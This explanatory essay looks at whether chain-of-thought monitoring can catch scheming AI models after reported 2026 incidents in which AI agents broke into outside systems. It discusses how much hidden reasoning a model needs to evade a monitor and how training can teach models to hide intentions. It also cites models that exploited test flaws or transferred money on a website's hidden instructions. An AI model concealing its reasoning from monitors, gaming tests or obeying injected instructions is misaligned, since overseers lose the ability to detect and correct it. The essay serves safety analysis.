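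After AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, some researchers lowered their estimates of how much hidden reasoning a model would need to scheme without showing it in visible text. They had assumed that the model would have to work out a whole plan in its hidden states, including how its monitors and developers would respond. They now think that much less could be enough to start with, if it made the rest of the reasoning easier to conceal. One of them still doubts that twice GPT-4's depth would be enough, but thinks 10 or 20 times might be.

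The incidents are weak evidence for any particular estimate of how much hidden reasoning an agent would need to get past a monitor, because the agents that successfully attacked Hugging Face do not seem to have faced a working one.

### Readable text that nobody read

Before that attack, OpenAI was not monitoring the chains-of-thought in its training runs and many of its internal tests. An OpenAI researcher later said that the company had mistakenly relied on isolating the agents from the outside world, and that it now monitors both. According to Hashim, many people have argued that better monitoring would have let OpenAI stop the attack much sooner. The argument failed in this case because nobody read the text in time, which a different architecture would not have changed.

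Whether text shows what a model intends depends largely on training. Korbak and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final result, so it treats the chain-of-thought much like a hidden state. The model can therefore write things there that it has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

Several kinds of training could change this, even in models without a latent design. Penalizing bad thoughts can teach a model to conceal them. Rewarding pleasant answers can have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning. Training heavily on results alone could also make the text drift away from ordinary language, since nothing rewards the model for staying understandable.

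### Whether written reasoning was ever reliable enough

Some critics conclude that chain-of-thought monitoring was always too fragile to be a basis for safety. It depends on model behaviors that developers don't fully control and that may disappear in better models. Readable text can also create false confidence, since people may believe they understand a model's aims when they have only read its account of them. On this view, developers would see the risks more clearly without the readable text.

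Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring can point to misconduct it has already exposed. Hashim notes that OpenAI credited it with helping to catch misaligned behaviour while training a new model in 2025. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which models wrote that they were exploiting flaws in their tests or following malicious instructions hidden on a website. In one, a model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. Reading the chain of thought has also revealed mistakes in the tests themselves, such as software faults that made a capable model fail.

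Both sides have a point, because finding something suspicious is much stronger evidence than finding nothing. Suppose, using invented figures and ignoring false alarms, that a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 tasks and its text reveals this in 60% of those cases. If a monitor reads the text and finds nothing, the chance that the model misbehaved falls from 1% to about 0.4%. If the text reveals only 20% of cases, the chance falls only to about 0.8%. The monitor still catches one case in five, which may be ample reason to use it, but finding nothing no longer provides much reassurance.

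Monitoring can therefore still help catch misconduct even when finding none is no longer good evidence that a model is safe. Korbak and colleagues proposed monitoring as an additional layer of protection and warned that a model could be misaligned without any sign of it in the text. The critics' objection applies mainly to developers who rely on monitoring as their primary protection.

### Being able to scheme unseen and doing it

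A deep looped model might be able to plan without writing anything down, but whether it pursues goals its developers did not intend depends on what it learned in training. An ordinary transformer could learn such goals too.

Most of the public evidence about Astra concerns what it can do without writing out its reasoning, or when told to reshape that reasoning or avoid detection. Some of its longer chains-of-thought also left out what had influenced its answers, which is closer to evidence about its ordinary behaviour. But a model can leave out an influence without intending to deceive, just as people often misjudge the reasons for their own decisions.

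The 2026 break-ins are evidence that AI agents can do serious harm without permission, but not that the agents planned it in hidden states, since much of what investigators know about the Hugging Face attack comes from what the agents wrote.

The lack of evidence for hidden scheming is only partly reassuring, because a model that schemed successfully in its hidden states would leave few signs in its text. The less a model needs to write, the more developers have to rely on other evidence, such as its actions, its behaviour when it doesn't appear to recognise a test, and what researchers can recover from its hidden states.
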